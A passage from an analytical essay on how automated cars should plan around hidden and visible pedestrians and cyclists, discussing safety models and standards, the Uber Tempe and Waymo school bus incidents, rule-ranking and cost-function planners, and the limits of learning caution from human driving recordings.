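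Yet the same document calls it "too defensive" to assume that hidden pedestrians move at the limit of human ability, since a car would then have to pass parked vehicles at less than 1 m/s from 5 metres away. Graubohm and colleagues say the two positions contradict each other. They also object that RSS is mainly a way to exclude responsibility, and that Mobileye does not explain how it assessed the remaining risk. A car can meet this standard and still be going too fast to avoid a hidden child, as is also true under negligence law.

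The different versions make more sense if the assumptions are meant to change with the place. Mobileye's *RSS explained the five rules for autonomous vehicle safety* says that drivers can't reasonably expect a pedestrian to jump into a main road, but should expect it near a school. In response, Mobileye's *AVs and the drive for pedestrian safety* proposes measures that include giving parked vehicles more room. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* adds that people instinctively drive with extra caution in a crowded drop-off zone. The Auckland and Nottingham measurements give little support to that claim, so developers who want the extra caution should specify it rather than rely on copying ordinary drivers.

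### IEEE 2846 and who sets the numbers

RSS does not specify the speeds and braking rates in its formulas. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* proposes that industry and standards bodies set them jointly, probably with regulators' help. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) says each society sets its own balance between safety and usefulness through these values. It asks what top speed a car should assume for a pedestrian behind a moving truck, but gives no figure.

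IEEE 2846, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in safety models for automated vehicles. Slides that the IEEE (2022) prepared shortly before the standard was published define "reasonably foreseeable" as technically possible and having "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". A child coming out from behind a parked van clearly meets that definition, at least on a residential street by day.

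The standard specifies which properties developers should limit, such as a hidden road user's acceleration, but the slides give the limits as symbols without values, so two developers could follow the standard and produce very different driving. The slides quote pedestrian speeds from the research literature, from an average of 1.5 m/s on an unsignalled crossing to a maximum of 12.4 m/s for a runner. Under the steady-speed formula, a car with a 0.2-second response that passes 3 metres from the hiding place could travel at 90 km/h if the developer assumes the lower speed, but only about 2 km/h if the developer assumes the higher one. The slides also include only one scenario with hidden road users, an intersection, although developers can combine or adapt the scenarios.

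The IEEE working group's page (*WG*) states that the standard doesn't cover errors in perception and prediction, and that following it doesn't guarantee safety. A companion document, IEEE 3321 (2024), offers methods for choosing values to suit the context and updating them as a situation develops. These methods come closer to what a school street needs, but the developer still has to choose the values.

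Regulators have mostly left the question open too. The slides mention only two relevant assumptions in existing regulations, both about how hard vehicles brake. Graubohm and colleagues report that the European Union's 2022 rules for automated vehicles require "risk minimising behaviour" around pedestrians who may be hidden, but don't describe that behaviour. The rules do set a pedestrian speed of 5 km/h for collision tests, which is half the speed a running child can reach.

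### Weighing seconds against harm

A planner can take into account how likely a hidden child is to step out at a particular place and time, as well as what the child could do. Suppose an automated car is about to pass 100 metres of parked cars, and let p be the chance that a child steps into its path 5 metres ahead during that stretch. The car responds in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s². If a child stepped out, the car would hit the child at 33 km/h if it had been travelling at 40 km/h, and at 17 km/h if it had been travelling at 30 km/h. At 20 km/h, it would stop in time.

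Based on the IIHS estimate for a similar impact, the risk of serious injury in the 33 km/h collision is 18 per cent. A reasonable guess for the 17 km/h collision is 5 per cent, since Monfort and Mueller's curve reaches 10 per cent only at 24 km/h. Both figures are based on data from adults and may be wrong for children.

To compare injuries with delay, someone has to decide how much delay is worth accepting to prevent one serious injury. Suppose the answer is 10,000 hours, or 36 million seconds, spread over many trips. The total cost of driving the stretch, in seconds, is then

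travel time + p × (risk of serious injury) × 36,000,000

The table gives this total for three values of p, which are illustrations and not measurements.

| Speed | Travel time | Midnight, p = 1 in 100 million | Ordinary afternoon, p = 1 in 1 million | School drop-off, p = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 9 s | **9.1** | 15.5 | 657 |
| 30 km/h | 12 s | 12.0 | **13.8** | 192 |
| 20 km/h | 18 s | 18.0 | 18.0 | **18.0** |

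The right speed past the same parked cars is 40 km/h at midnight, 30 in the afternoon and 20 at drop-off. Slowing from 40 to 30 adds 3 seconds and removes most of the risk of injury. Slowing from 30 to 20 adds another 6 seconds and removes the rest, which is worthwhile only if p is above about 1 in 300,000.

At drop-off, 20 km/h would still be the best of the three speeds if the estimate of p were 30 times too high, or the value placed on an injury 30 times too large. The afternoon result could change with an error of only a factor of four in either direction. Developers can therefore justify slowing down near a school without precise probabilities, but they need reasonably good ones to justify going faster elsewhere.

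The example leaves out deaths, minor injuries and children who appear closer than 5 metres, all of which favour a lower speed. It also leaves out the time that drivers behind would lose. If the car is empty, as Waymo's was in Santa Monica, and nobody is following, the delay hardly matters and the case for slowing down is even stronger.

Driving at any speed above a crawl means accepting some risk to hidden children, though some people will object to weighing a child's injury against seconds of delay for other people. Under German law, this comparison doesn't arise when a child is visible, because the driver must rule out danger. A developer who picks a pedestrian speed of 0.84 m/s has made a similar trade for hidden children without stating it, so the public can't dispute the choice.

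### Where the probabilities could come from

Graubohm and colleagues point out that nobody can quantify the remaining risk without knowing how often pedestrians enter the lane from hidden places in the area where the vehicle operates. Researchers could count these events directly. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) takes a similar approach, converting counts of events at intersections into hourly rates.

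Researchers can roughly estimate p from the number of children who step out without looking each hour. At 40 km/h, a car covers 5 metres in 0.45 seconds, so a child appears less than 5 metres ahead only by stepping out in the last 0.45 seconds before the car reaches that spot. If one such child steps out every hour along the 100 metres, the chance for each passing car is 0.45 divided by 3,600, or 1 in 8,000. The drop-off figure in the table therefore corresponds to slightly less than one such child an hour, and the afternoon figure to about one every five days of continuous observation. Most children look before they cross, so researchers should count only those who don't.

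Roadside cameras would produce these counts much faster than the cars themselves. If an event hasn't happened in n independent trials, its probability is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. To show that p is under 1 in 300,000, a fleet would need about 900,000 passes without a child stepping out at the critical distance. A camera would need only about 110 hours without a child crossing heedlessly, because it would record any child who did, whether or not a car was coming. Fleets could still contribute by pooling passes along similar streets, and by recording children who step out far enough ahead to be in no danger.

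Crash records are a poorer source, because they leave out every child who stepped out when no car was near or when a careful driver stopped. They may still help rank streets by danger. The planner could then use school calendars, bus timetables and maps of playgrounds to determine when and where to raise p.

The car can also update the estimate from what it sees. If a cue is 50 times as common just before a child runs out as at other times, it raises a small probability about 50-fold. A ball rolling between two parked cars might be such a cue. On an ordinary afternoon, it would raise p from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 20,000, well above the 1 in 300,000 at which 20 km/h becomes the best of the three speeds. Children playing on the pavement would also raise p, because one of them might run out, and so might a friend hidden behind the van.

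## How should a car treat pedestrians and cyclists it can see?

A planner has to allow for what a child on the kerb may do next, even when the child is in plain view and the planner doesn't need to assume a hidden pedestrian. Until the first step, a child about to run across the road looks much like one waiting for a friend. Cyclists hold a steadier course, but they can swerve in well under a second.

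Prediction software can assign probabilities to several possible paths, such as a 95 per cent chance that a child will wait and a 5 per cent chance that the child will run into the road. A planner that uses only the most likely path will drive past as if the child were certain to wait. Averaging the paths doesn't help. If a cyclist will pass to the left or right of a pothole, the average path goes straight through it.

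Because the child is visible, the car can start braking at the first step, but a step can still come too late. Dividing the stopping distance by the speed gives the length of the period, just before the car arrives, in which it can no longer stop for someone who steps into its path:

t + v/(2a)

If a car responds in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s², it cannot stop in time for a child who steps out when it is less than 1.2 seconds away at 50 km/h. That period falls to 0.8 seconds at 30 km/h and 0.6 seconds at 20 km/h, so driving slower leaves less time in which a child could step out too late for the car to stop.

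### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, who was supposed to be supervising the software, was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

According to the NTSB, the car was traveling at 44 mph when its sensors first detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The software initially classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object", and then classified her as a bicycle for a while. To predict an object's path, the software used the object's past positions and a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane. It discarded the past positions every time the class changed. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, it predicted that she would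 either stay still outside the car's path or travel along the next lane.

The software gave no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their measured movement that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, and it never classified this woman as one. The NTSB concluded that the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. The city later counted 66 pedestrians in 24 hours on a 500-foot stretch of that road with no pavement, although a nearby concert probably raised the number. Brick paving on the central reservation also looked like a path, despite signs prohibiting crossing.

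The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph. It then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms. It was also designed not to brake hard if braking could make a collision less severe but not prevent it.

A careful driver would have slowed down even without identifying the woman, because something was moving across an open road at night. At 3.9 seconds before impact the car was 74 metres away, and steady braking at 2.7 m/s², less than half the maximum that Uber's software allowed, would have stopped it in time. Uber had switched off the car's Volvo emergency braking system during automated driving. When Volvo simulated the crash with that system on, the car missed the woman in 17 of 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to get across, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.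 The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

The NTSB also found that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, and that the woman broke Arizona law by crossing where she did. Neither finding excuses the software's failure to predict her path. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when it reclassifies the object, and to brake as hard as allowed to make a collision less severe. Developers can go further and have the software assume that an unidentified object in the road may be a person who will keep walking.

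### Crossings, overtaking distances and car doors

Only some norms for driving near visible people specify a number, so the developer has to find one for the rest. The table compares the Highway Code, as revised in 2022, with the German road traffic regulations.

| Situation | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Overtaking a cyclist | At least 1.5 m at up to 30 mph, more at higher speeds (rule 163) | At least 1.5 m in town, 2 m elsewhere (§5(4)) |
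| Passing a pedestrian who is walking in the road | At least 2 m, at low speed (rule 163) | Same as for a cyclist |
| Zebra crossing | Must give way to people on it, should give way to people waiting (rule 195) | Must let people cross if they evidently want to, and approach at moderate speed (§26) |
| Cyclist beside parked cars | Cyclists should leave a door's width, or 1 m (rule 67) | No figure |
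| Children | Slow down, no figure | Rule out danger, no figure (§3(2a)) |

At a zebra crossing, a car that gives way only to people who have already stepped out can approach too fast for someone who is still waiting. Both countries ask drivers to consider that person too, so the software has to estimate who wants to cross. When the estimate is uncertain, the planner can keep the car slow enough to stop at the line, until the person has crossed or clearly turned away. British drivers turning into a side road should also give way to people waiting to cross it, and a planner that looks for pedestrians only at marked crossings would miss them.

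Developers also have to decide where to measure the overtaking distance from. A cyclist beside parked cars may have to swerve a metre if someone opens a door, which cuts a 1.5-metre gap to half a metre. A careful driver looks for people in the parked cars and either leaves a wider gap or stays behind until the cyclist has passed the cars. The planner can do the same by measuring the gap from the furthest the cyclist may swerve into the lane during the overtake.

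A car that slows down still needs to leave that gap. A 4.5-metre car passing a bicycle travelling at 18 km/h is alongside it for about 0.7 seconds at 50 km/h, but for 1.9 seconds at 30 km/h. The slower car would do less harm in a collision, but the cyclist has more time to swerve into it.

Under rule 163, drivers should wait behind if the road is too narrow to leave the recommended distance. The car then has to keep far enough back to stop if the person ahead falls. At 18 km/h it needs 6.8 metres to stop if it takes a second to respond, and 2.8 metres if it takes 0.2 seconds.

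Children need more than the standard gap, because a child running at 10 km/h covers 1.5 metres in about half a second. The steady-speed formula for hidden pedestrians also applies to visible ones. For a car with a 0.2-second response time and a pedestrian 1.5 metres from its path, the formula gives a limit of 37 km/h if the pedestrian walks and 17 km/h if they run. Developers can use the higher limit for an adult strolling along the pavement and the lower one for a child playing there.

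### Overtaking beside a solid line

These norms sometimes conflict with other traffic rules. Suppose a car 2 metres wide is following a cyclist in a lane 3.5 metres wide, beside a solid centre line that drivers may not cross. The line continues for another 300 metres, and the speed limit is 50 km/h. The cyclist is riding at 18 km/h, with their outer side 1 metre from the kerb. British drivers may cross a solid line to overtake a cyclist only if the cyclist is travelling at 10 mph (16 km/h) or less.

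| Plan | Gap to cyclist | Short of 1.5 m by | Over the line by | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 0.5 m | 1 m | 0 | 0 |
| Split the difference | 1 m | 0.5 m | 0.5 m | 0 |
| Overtake with the full gap | 1.5 m | 0 | 1 m | 0 |
| Wait until the line ends | n/a | 0 | 0 | 38 s |

Developers can write the two rules as hard constraints, which every plan must satisfy. The planner then discards the first three plans and waits, which is also the lawful choice. Hard constraints work less well once something has gone wrong. If the cyclist wobbles while the car is overtaking and the gap shrinks to 1.2 metres, every available plan may break a constraint. Unless a developer has added a fallback, the planner then has no basis for preferring a gap of 1.2 metres to one of 0.3 metres.

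Temporal logic adds time to the rules. In linear temporal logic, G means "always", F means "eventually", and "p U q" means that p stays true until q becomes true, as q eventually must. A developer could write:

- G(beside cyclist → gap ≥ 1.5 m)
- G(not over a solid line)
- behind cyclist U (line is broken and opposite lane is clear)

The car again waits, and now the rules also specify when it may stop waiting. A computer can check such formulas for conflicts before the car drives. For example, if someone adds a rule that the car must be ahead of the cyclist within 30 seconds, the check will show that no plan can satisfy every rule, because the cyclist needs 60 seconds to reach the end of the line. This notation suits crossings, where the car must wait until the pedestrian is clear. But a formula in plain temporal logic is either true or false, so a 10-centimetre shortfall and a collision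 course count as equal failures.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) proposes scoring violations instead. The paper came from nuTonomy, a company that was developing automated cars. In a rulebook, each rule scores a plan zero if the plan complies, and higher the worse the violation. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds above the limit, and a collision rule might measure the kinetic energy that reaches human bodies. The developer ranks the rules. If every rule is ranked against every other, the planner compares two plans on the top rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie. No plan is ruled out, so the planner can always pick the least bad one.

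If the rulebook ranks both the gap and the line above delay, the car waits behind the cyclist. If delay ranks first, the car overtakes. It crosses the line by a metre if the gap ranks second, or stays in its lane and passes the cyclist at half a metre if the line does. Censi and colleagues ran a similar test with a stationary vehicle in place of the cyclist and with a rule against getting stuck ranked highest. The planner crossed the line when clearance outranked lane-keeping, and passed too close when the order was reversed.

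Developers can also leave two rules unranked, or give them equal rank and merge them into a weighted sum. In the cyclist case, a weighted sum of the shortfall and the distance over the line would lead the car to one extreme or the other, depending on which weight is larger, and the compromise at 1 metre could at best tie. Penalties that grow with the square of the violation would favour the compromise, even though it breaks both rules.

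A strict ranking makes the car's priorities easy to inspect. It also means that no time saving can justify even the slightest violation of a higher rule, so the developer has to choose the thresholds carefully. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the road rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in a dozen ranked groups. They argue that regulators should set the safety and liability rankings after public debate and leave the rest to manufacturers.

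A cost function converts everything into one number. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, generate many possible paths for the car, estimate the risk that each path creates for every person nearby, and choose the path with the lowest combined cost of risk, discomfort and lost progress. They define risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. Harm depends on the change in a road user's speed, which for road user A hit by B is

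Δv = m_B/(m_A + m_B) × relative speed

where m_A and m_B are their masses. If a 1,500-kilogram car at 50 km/h runs into a cyclist who weighs 90 kilograms with the bicycle and is moving at 18 km/h, the cyclist's speed changes by 30 km/h and the car's by 2. Geisslinger and colleagues then use American crash records to convert Δv into a probability of serious injury, with separate curves for people inside and outside vehicles.

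At the earlier exchange rate of 10,000 hours of delay per serious injury, waiting 38 seconds is worthwhile if overtaking adds more than about a one-in-a-million chance of a serious injury. Below that, the cost function makes the car overtake. The function penalizes the risk from possible oncoming traffic but not crossing the solid line itself, so the car would cross it illegally on an empty road with a long view. To prevent reckless trades, Geisslinger and colleagues set a maximum acceptable risk, which the car may exceed only if every available path does. They illustrate this with a car that stays behind cyclists because overtaking them is too dangerous.

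For ordinary driving, a developer can combine these methods by ranking the law and the minimum gap above avoiding delay, then using a cost function to choose among the remaining plans. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the maximum risk and the weights in the cost function for society to decide.

### Whose risk should count most?

When a car overtakes a cyclist, leaving more room usually brings it closer to oncoming traffic. The next table compares three positions for the car, using invented risk scores. The last column gives the cyclist's risk triple weight.

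| Gap to cyclist | Cyclist | Passenger | Oncoming driver | Total | Average difference between two people | Total with cyclist × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 12 | 2 | 2 | **16** | 6.7 | 40 |
| 1.5 m | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | **0** | 30 |
| 1.8 m | 4 | 8 | 8 | 20 | 2.7 | **28** |

The car is 1 metre from the cyclist if it minimises total risk, 1.5 metres if it equalises risk, and 1.8 metres if it gives extra weight to the person without protection.

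The argument for choosing the lowest total harm is that it leads to the fewest injuries. It also protects cyclists more than it may appear to, because the harm estimate already includes the worse injuries they suffer in a collision. But a total can obscure who bears the risk. With four passengers in the car instead of one, a simple total would count four people's risk against the cyclist's, and the car would move closer to the bicycle.

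People who favour equal risk object to making one person carry a large risk so that others can travel slightly more safely. But a planner can also make risks more equal by endangering the passengers without helping the cyclist. Equality is therefore a poor goal on its own, though it can help a planner choose between car positions with similar total risk.

The case for giving extra weight to the safety of people outside vehicles is that vehicles create most of the danger. A cyclist adds little mass or speed to the road, while a passenger benefits from a heavy vehicle and its airbags. Britain's draft principles, under which vehicles should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group, are broadly consistent with this view. But an oncoming driver put at risk when a car overtakes a bicycle did not choose that risk, and buyers may prefer a car that puts its own passengers first. Giving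 too much weight to people outside vehicles also increases the total risk.

Geisslinger and colleagues combine several principles in a risk cost that includes the average risk, the average difference in risk between people, and the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. The last term is meant to protect the worst-off, but if a head-on crash has a higher harm score than a collision with the bicycle, it pushes the car back towards the cyclist even when oncoming traffic is rare.

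Geisslinger and colleagues also subtract a discount for responsibility, so that the risk to a person who breaks traffic rules counts for less, because they want to discourage pedestrians from exploiting cars that always stop. But the discount would have applied to the woman in Tempe, and it would apply to a child who runs out after a ball, even though Austrian drivers are not allowed to assume that children will follow the rules. The formula as printed also divides the total risk by the number of people but does not divide the discount. With three people present, a discount of more than a third would make the calculated cost fall as the danger to the rule-breaker rose. Geisslinger and colleagues say that the algorithm should never seek such danger, so developers should check the scaling before they use the formula.

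The method also excludes personal characteristics such as age, to avoid valuing one person's life above another's. But a careful driver treats children differently because they behave unpredictably, as German law requires. A developer can address both concerns by using age to predict what someone may do, but not to decide how much their injury counts. The prediction method also needs attention, because Geisslinger and colleagues use a bell curve centred on the most likely path, which is a poor fit for a child who will either stand still or run.

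The planner, with equal weights, was tested in 2,000 simulated scenarios against a "selfish" planner that considered only the car's own risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, it produced much lower risks for people outside the car, especially pedestrians and cyclists, with little added risk to the car. The simulated collisions were weaker evidence of this benefit, because the harm to pedestrians and cyclists was about the same under both planners. There were few collisions, and the simulated people did not react to the car, so the test could not evaluate the responsibility term.

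Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, point out that risk can look different from each person's position. A cyclist who has a car in full view can predict its movements better than a driver who has that car in a blind spot. In 683 simulated scenarios, they compared planners that minimised the automated car's own risk, everyone else's, or both together. Compared with minimising only the car's own risk, minimising both raised the car's risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. Minimising only other people's risk did worst overall because it put so much risk on the car. The scenarios were junctions, merges and a motorway, so the results are only indirect evidence about bicycles, but they support limiting the extra weight given to anyone's risk.

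The planner usually doesn't have to choose between principles. Waiting behind the cyclist or slowing down near a child lowers the risk to nearly everyone, and the only drawback is a delay. If the car has to overtake, giving the cyclist's risk moderately more weight is easier to defend than simply adding up everyone's risk, because the cyclist lacks the protection that people in cars have.

### The school bus in Austin

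The American rule on school buses is unusually clear and cautious. In Texas, a driver who meets a stopped bus with its signals on must stop and stay stopped, whether or not a child is in sight. In temporal logic, this is "stay stopped U signals off", where U means "until".

Waymo's cars broke this rule repeatedly in the autumn of 2025. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company explained that its software also had a feature to avoid impeding priority vehicles, including school buses. After an update changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, it sometimes classified a stopped Waymo as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. In November, Waymo updated every car so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over keeping out of its way. The company knew of 12 related citations and no collisions, but the lack of collisions may be partly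 luck. The Austin school district said in a letter, described in WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, that one car had passed a bus while a student was still in the road.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a different failure on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students in Austin. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still extended. Nobody was hurt.

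Reordering the rules could not have prevented this, because the rule does not apply once the software treats the signals as off. The Tempe software failed in a similar way, because it would take special care around the woman only if it classified her as a pedestrian. A developer therefore has to decide how much evidence the car needs before it stops being cautious.

Suppose the car's own cameras indicate a 90 per cent chance that the signals are active, and remote assistants answer such questions correctly 95 per cent of the time. After a "No", the chance that they are active is still

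(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 32 per cent

These numbers are invented, and the NTSB has not published how confident the software was or what the assistant could see. But waiting unnecessarily would have delayed an empty car by a few seconds, while driving on could have killed a child, so one answer should not be enough to let the car proceed. Waymo could require a second person to agree, or keep the car stopped until its own cameras show that the stop arms have folded away. Waymo could also have the car ask a simpler question, because "no" might have meant either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off.

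Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus that morning had human drivers, and four of those went by before the Waymo car moved. A careful driver would have stayed where the Waymo car first stopped. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo said that it was safer around school buses than human drivers are, and mentioned more than 10,000 violations a year by humans in Austin. Comparing the violation rates would require knowing how often each group met a stopped bus.

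Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks what should make a company suspend service once it has proof its cars are breaking a traffic law. Waymo refused the school district's request to stay off the roads while school buses were running. A pause during those hours would have avoided the problem without changing the software, though Waymo would have provided fewer rides on school mornings and afternoons.

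## Can caution be learned from recordings of human driving?

The planners described so far need someone to specify what the car should be careful about and how careful it should be. Developers can instead record people driving and train a policy to imitate them, a method called imitation learning. This can help because good driving depends on more cues than anyone could list. For example, a policy might learn a careful driver's habit of slowing outside a school without anyone writing a rule about schools.

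### How imitation learning works

Developers start with recorded scenes. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes a network trained at Waymo on about 60 days of expert driving. Each scene is a set of overhead images showing the road layout, traffic lights, speed limit, intended route and the car's own recent path. Other road users appear as plain boxes. Each scene is paired with the path the human driver took over the next two seconds.

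The network predicts a path, and a loss function measures how far that path is from the recorded one. For speed, the loss is the absolute difference between the predicted and recorded values, and position and heading have similar terms. Training adjusts the network, example by example, to reduce the total loss.

A policy can do well on this measure and still drive badly. The recordings show scenes that resulted from human driving, but on the road the policy has to handle the results of its own. A small steering error takes the car off the line that people drive, where the policy has fewer examples to go by, so its next error is likely to be bigger. Bansal and colleagues tested a network trained purely by imitation in 20 variations of a simulated bend, starting the car off-centre on the approach, and it never recovered. They then added altered recordings to the training data, in which the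 car was up to half a metre or 60 degrees out of place and returned to its original path. The network trained with these recovered in half of the variations.

The same problem affects speed. Careful drivers slow down before they reach a school, so recordings of them contain hardly any examples of someone arriving at 50 km/h and having to correct for it, and a policy that arrives too fast has little to copy. Developers can ask an expert what to do in the situations the policy gets into, but *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) points out that they may not be able to put a human driver into dangerous ones.

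### Why caution is harder to copy than steering

The driver's reason for slowing is often missing from the recording. Waymo's network received only the last second of other road users' movements, so if a driver slowed because a child went behind a van three seconds earlier, the input would no longer contain that child. The listed inputs also left out the time of day, and a plain box representing a car can't show that its door is ajar. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard that makes an expert brake as a hidden confounder, a cause that shapes the data without appearing in it. The learner receives two scenes that look the same, although the driver slowed in only one of them.

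Slowing for a latent hazard is also rare, and usually nothing happens afterwards. If streets that call for it make up 1 per cent of driving, and one driver in ten slows on them, 60 days of recordings contain less than an hour and a half of this behaviour. Nothing in the recordings distinguishes a driver who slows out of caution from one who is looking for a parking space, because no child appears in either case. Searching the recordings for interesting events doesn't help much. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Waymo's search of 6.4 million miles of driving for rare and difficult situations, in which all the criteria for pedestrian scenes required a pedestrian to be present.

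Even when the recordings contain enough examples, the policy may learn to slow in response to the wrong cue. De Haan and colleagues give the example of a camera whose view includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The policy can predict braking almost perfectly from the light, but on the road it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after braking has begun. The car's past speed can mislead a policy in the same way. Bansal and colleagues warn that a network may learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing down. They hid the car's past path in half of their training examples to prevent this.

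De Haan and colleagues also report an experiment in which Wang and colleagues used a realistic video game to compare driving policies with and without access to the car's past positions. The policy with this history predicted human actions better but drove worse, averaging 6.5 collisions against 3.4, although the results varied widely. On a school street, the wrong cue might be a speed hump. If most recorded schools have humps outside, a policy that slows only for humps will appear careful at those schools but won't slow at a school without one.

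### When 10 drivers in 100 slow down

Suppose 100 drivers pass the same parked van outside the same school, and ten slow to 30 km/h while 90 continue at 50 km/h. The input to a policy trained on these drivers doesn't indicate which group to imitate, so the speed it learns depends on the loss function and on how its predictions are converted into actions. The last column of the table assumes that a child steps out 13.5 metres ahead of a car that responds in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s².

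| What the policy learns to do | Speed past the van | Speed on reaching the child |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise the squared error, which gives the mean | 48 km/h | 18 km/h |
| Minimise the absolute error, which gives the median | 50 km/h | 24 km/h |
| Choose the most common speed | 50 km/h | 24 km/h |
| Choose at random in proportion to the drivers | 30 km/h on one pass in ten, otherwise 50 | stops in time, or 24 km/h |

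None of the 100 people drove at 48 km/h, and a car at that speed still hits the child. Copying the most common speed ignores how the careful minority drove. The random policy reproduces the mix of driving in the traffic, so it is careful on one pass in ten.

More recordings of the same traffic would help only if the ten drivers slowed because of something the sensors can record, such as children's feet under the van. The policy could then learn to slow whenever it detects them. If some drivers are careful and others aren't in exactly the same scene, more recordings would only make the estimate of 48 km/h more precise. Someone would still have to decide which drivers the policy should copy.

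### What people do and what they would endorse

That decision depends on the difference between observed behaviour, which is what people do, and endorsed behaviour, which is what they would consider right if they knew the relevant facts and had thought it over. In Auckland, drivers passed children waiting to cross at about 53 km/h on average but said they would drive at 34 km/h. A recording would capture the higher speed, so a questionnaire comes closer to endorsed behaviour.

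These drivers answered quickly at a petrol station, and some may just have said what sounded responsible. To endorse 34 km/h on reflection, they would need to know roughly how often a child runs out and how many seconds they would lose, and to consider the question as a parent on the pavement as well as a driver in a hurry. Some might then settle on 40 km/h, but probably few would choose 53, given how far a car travels before it can stop from that speed.

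Recordings are still useful where people mostly drive the way they think, on reflection, they should, as in keeping to a lane or taking turns at a junction, but they are a poor guide where most drivers fall short of their own standards. *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* proposes judging automated vehicles against the range of human behaviour in more than 7.5 million paths recorded by drones, for example by checking whether a vehicle's behaviour falls between the 5th and 95th percentiles. In the example above, that range would run from 30 to 50 km/h and accept both kinds of driver. If only four drivers in 100 slowed down, 30 km/h would fall outside the range, and a careful vehicle would look abnormal. The proposal is untested, and a drone can't record whether a driver had noticed the children.

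### Selecting careful drivers

The simplest remedy is to copy only the careful drivers, or to give their recordings more weight. The endorsement of careful driving then comes from whoever selects or weights the recordings. In the example, a policy that learns the median switches to 30 km/h once each careful driver counts more than nine times as much as each of the others. A policy that learns the mean has to count each careful driver 27 times as much even to get down to 35 km/h.

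Careful drivers could be selected by whether they slow where the view is blocked and speed up again once it clears. This is a better test than a driver's crash record, because nearly everyone who passes a school too fast does so without crashing. It is also better than selecting people who drive slowly everywhere, since some of them are lost or timid. Software would have to work out from each recording what the driver could see, as the planners for hidden pedestrians do. Reviewers could then check a sample for drivers who slowed for some other reason.

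### Adding penalties for bad outcomes

Early researchers kept the ordinary recordings and added penalties for bad outcomes. Bansal and colleagues penalised any predicted path that overlapped another road user or left the road. In a random half of the training examples, they also ignored the human's action and trained the policy on the penalties alone. In 20 simulated encounters with a parked car, the version with all these changes collided in 10 per cent, while the other versions collided in about half. The version with all the changes later drove a real car.

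None of these tests involved a hidden person, and the network could not have learned to allow for one from the penalty, which applies only when the predicted path overlaps someone in the recording. If nobody in the recording steps out from behind a van, the penalty is zero whether the car passes the van at 20 km/h or 50 km/h.

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined imitation with reinforcement learning, in which a policy tries out actions in a simulator and learns to maximise its reward. They cut more than 100,000 miles of Waymo driving in San Francisco into ten-second segments and ranked these by difficulty, measured as how likely Waymo's existing planner was to have a collision or near miss. Their reward penalised the policy for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road. The table compares policies trained on the hardest 10 per cent of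 segments. It shows how often each policy collided or left the road in the hardest 1 per cent of test segments, and how far it got along the route compared with the human driver across all segments.

| Policy | Failures in the hardest 1% | Progress along the route |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of recorded actions | 5.8% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in the simulator | 4.2% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.3% | 71% |
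| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 2.6% | 88% |

In difficult scenes, the combined policy failed 38 per cent less often than the better of the two imitative policies, but it covered less ground. It had no such advantage across all the test segments, where it failed in 2.8 per cent and imitation with practice failed in 2.5 per cent, a difference within the variation between training runs.

Lu and colleagues show one encounter with a vulnerable road user, in which a pedestrian gets out of a double-parked car. The imitative policy hits the pedestrian, while the combined policy leaves enough room. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and their reward measures distance to other vehicles, not to pedestrians. The simulator also replayed the recorded movements of all other road users, so a child could run into the road only if one had done so in front of a Waymo car in the original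 recording.

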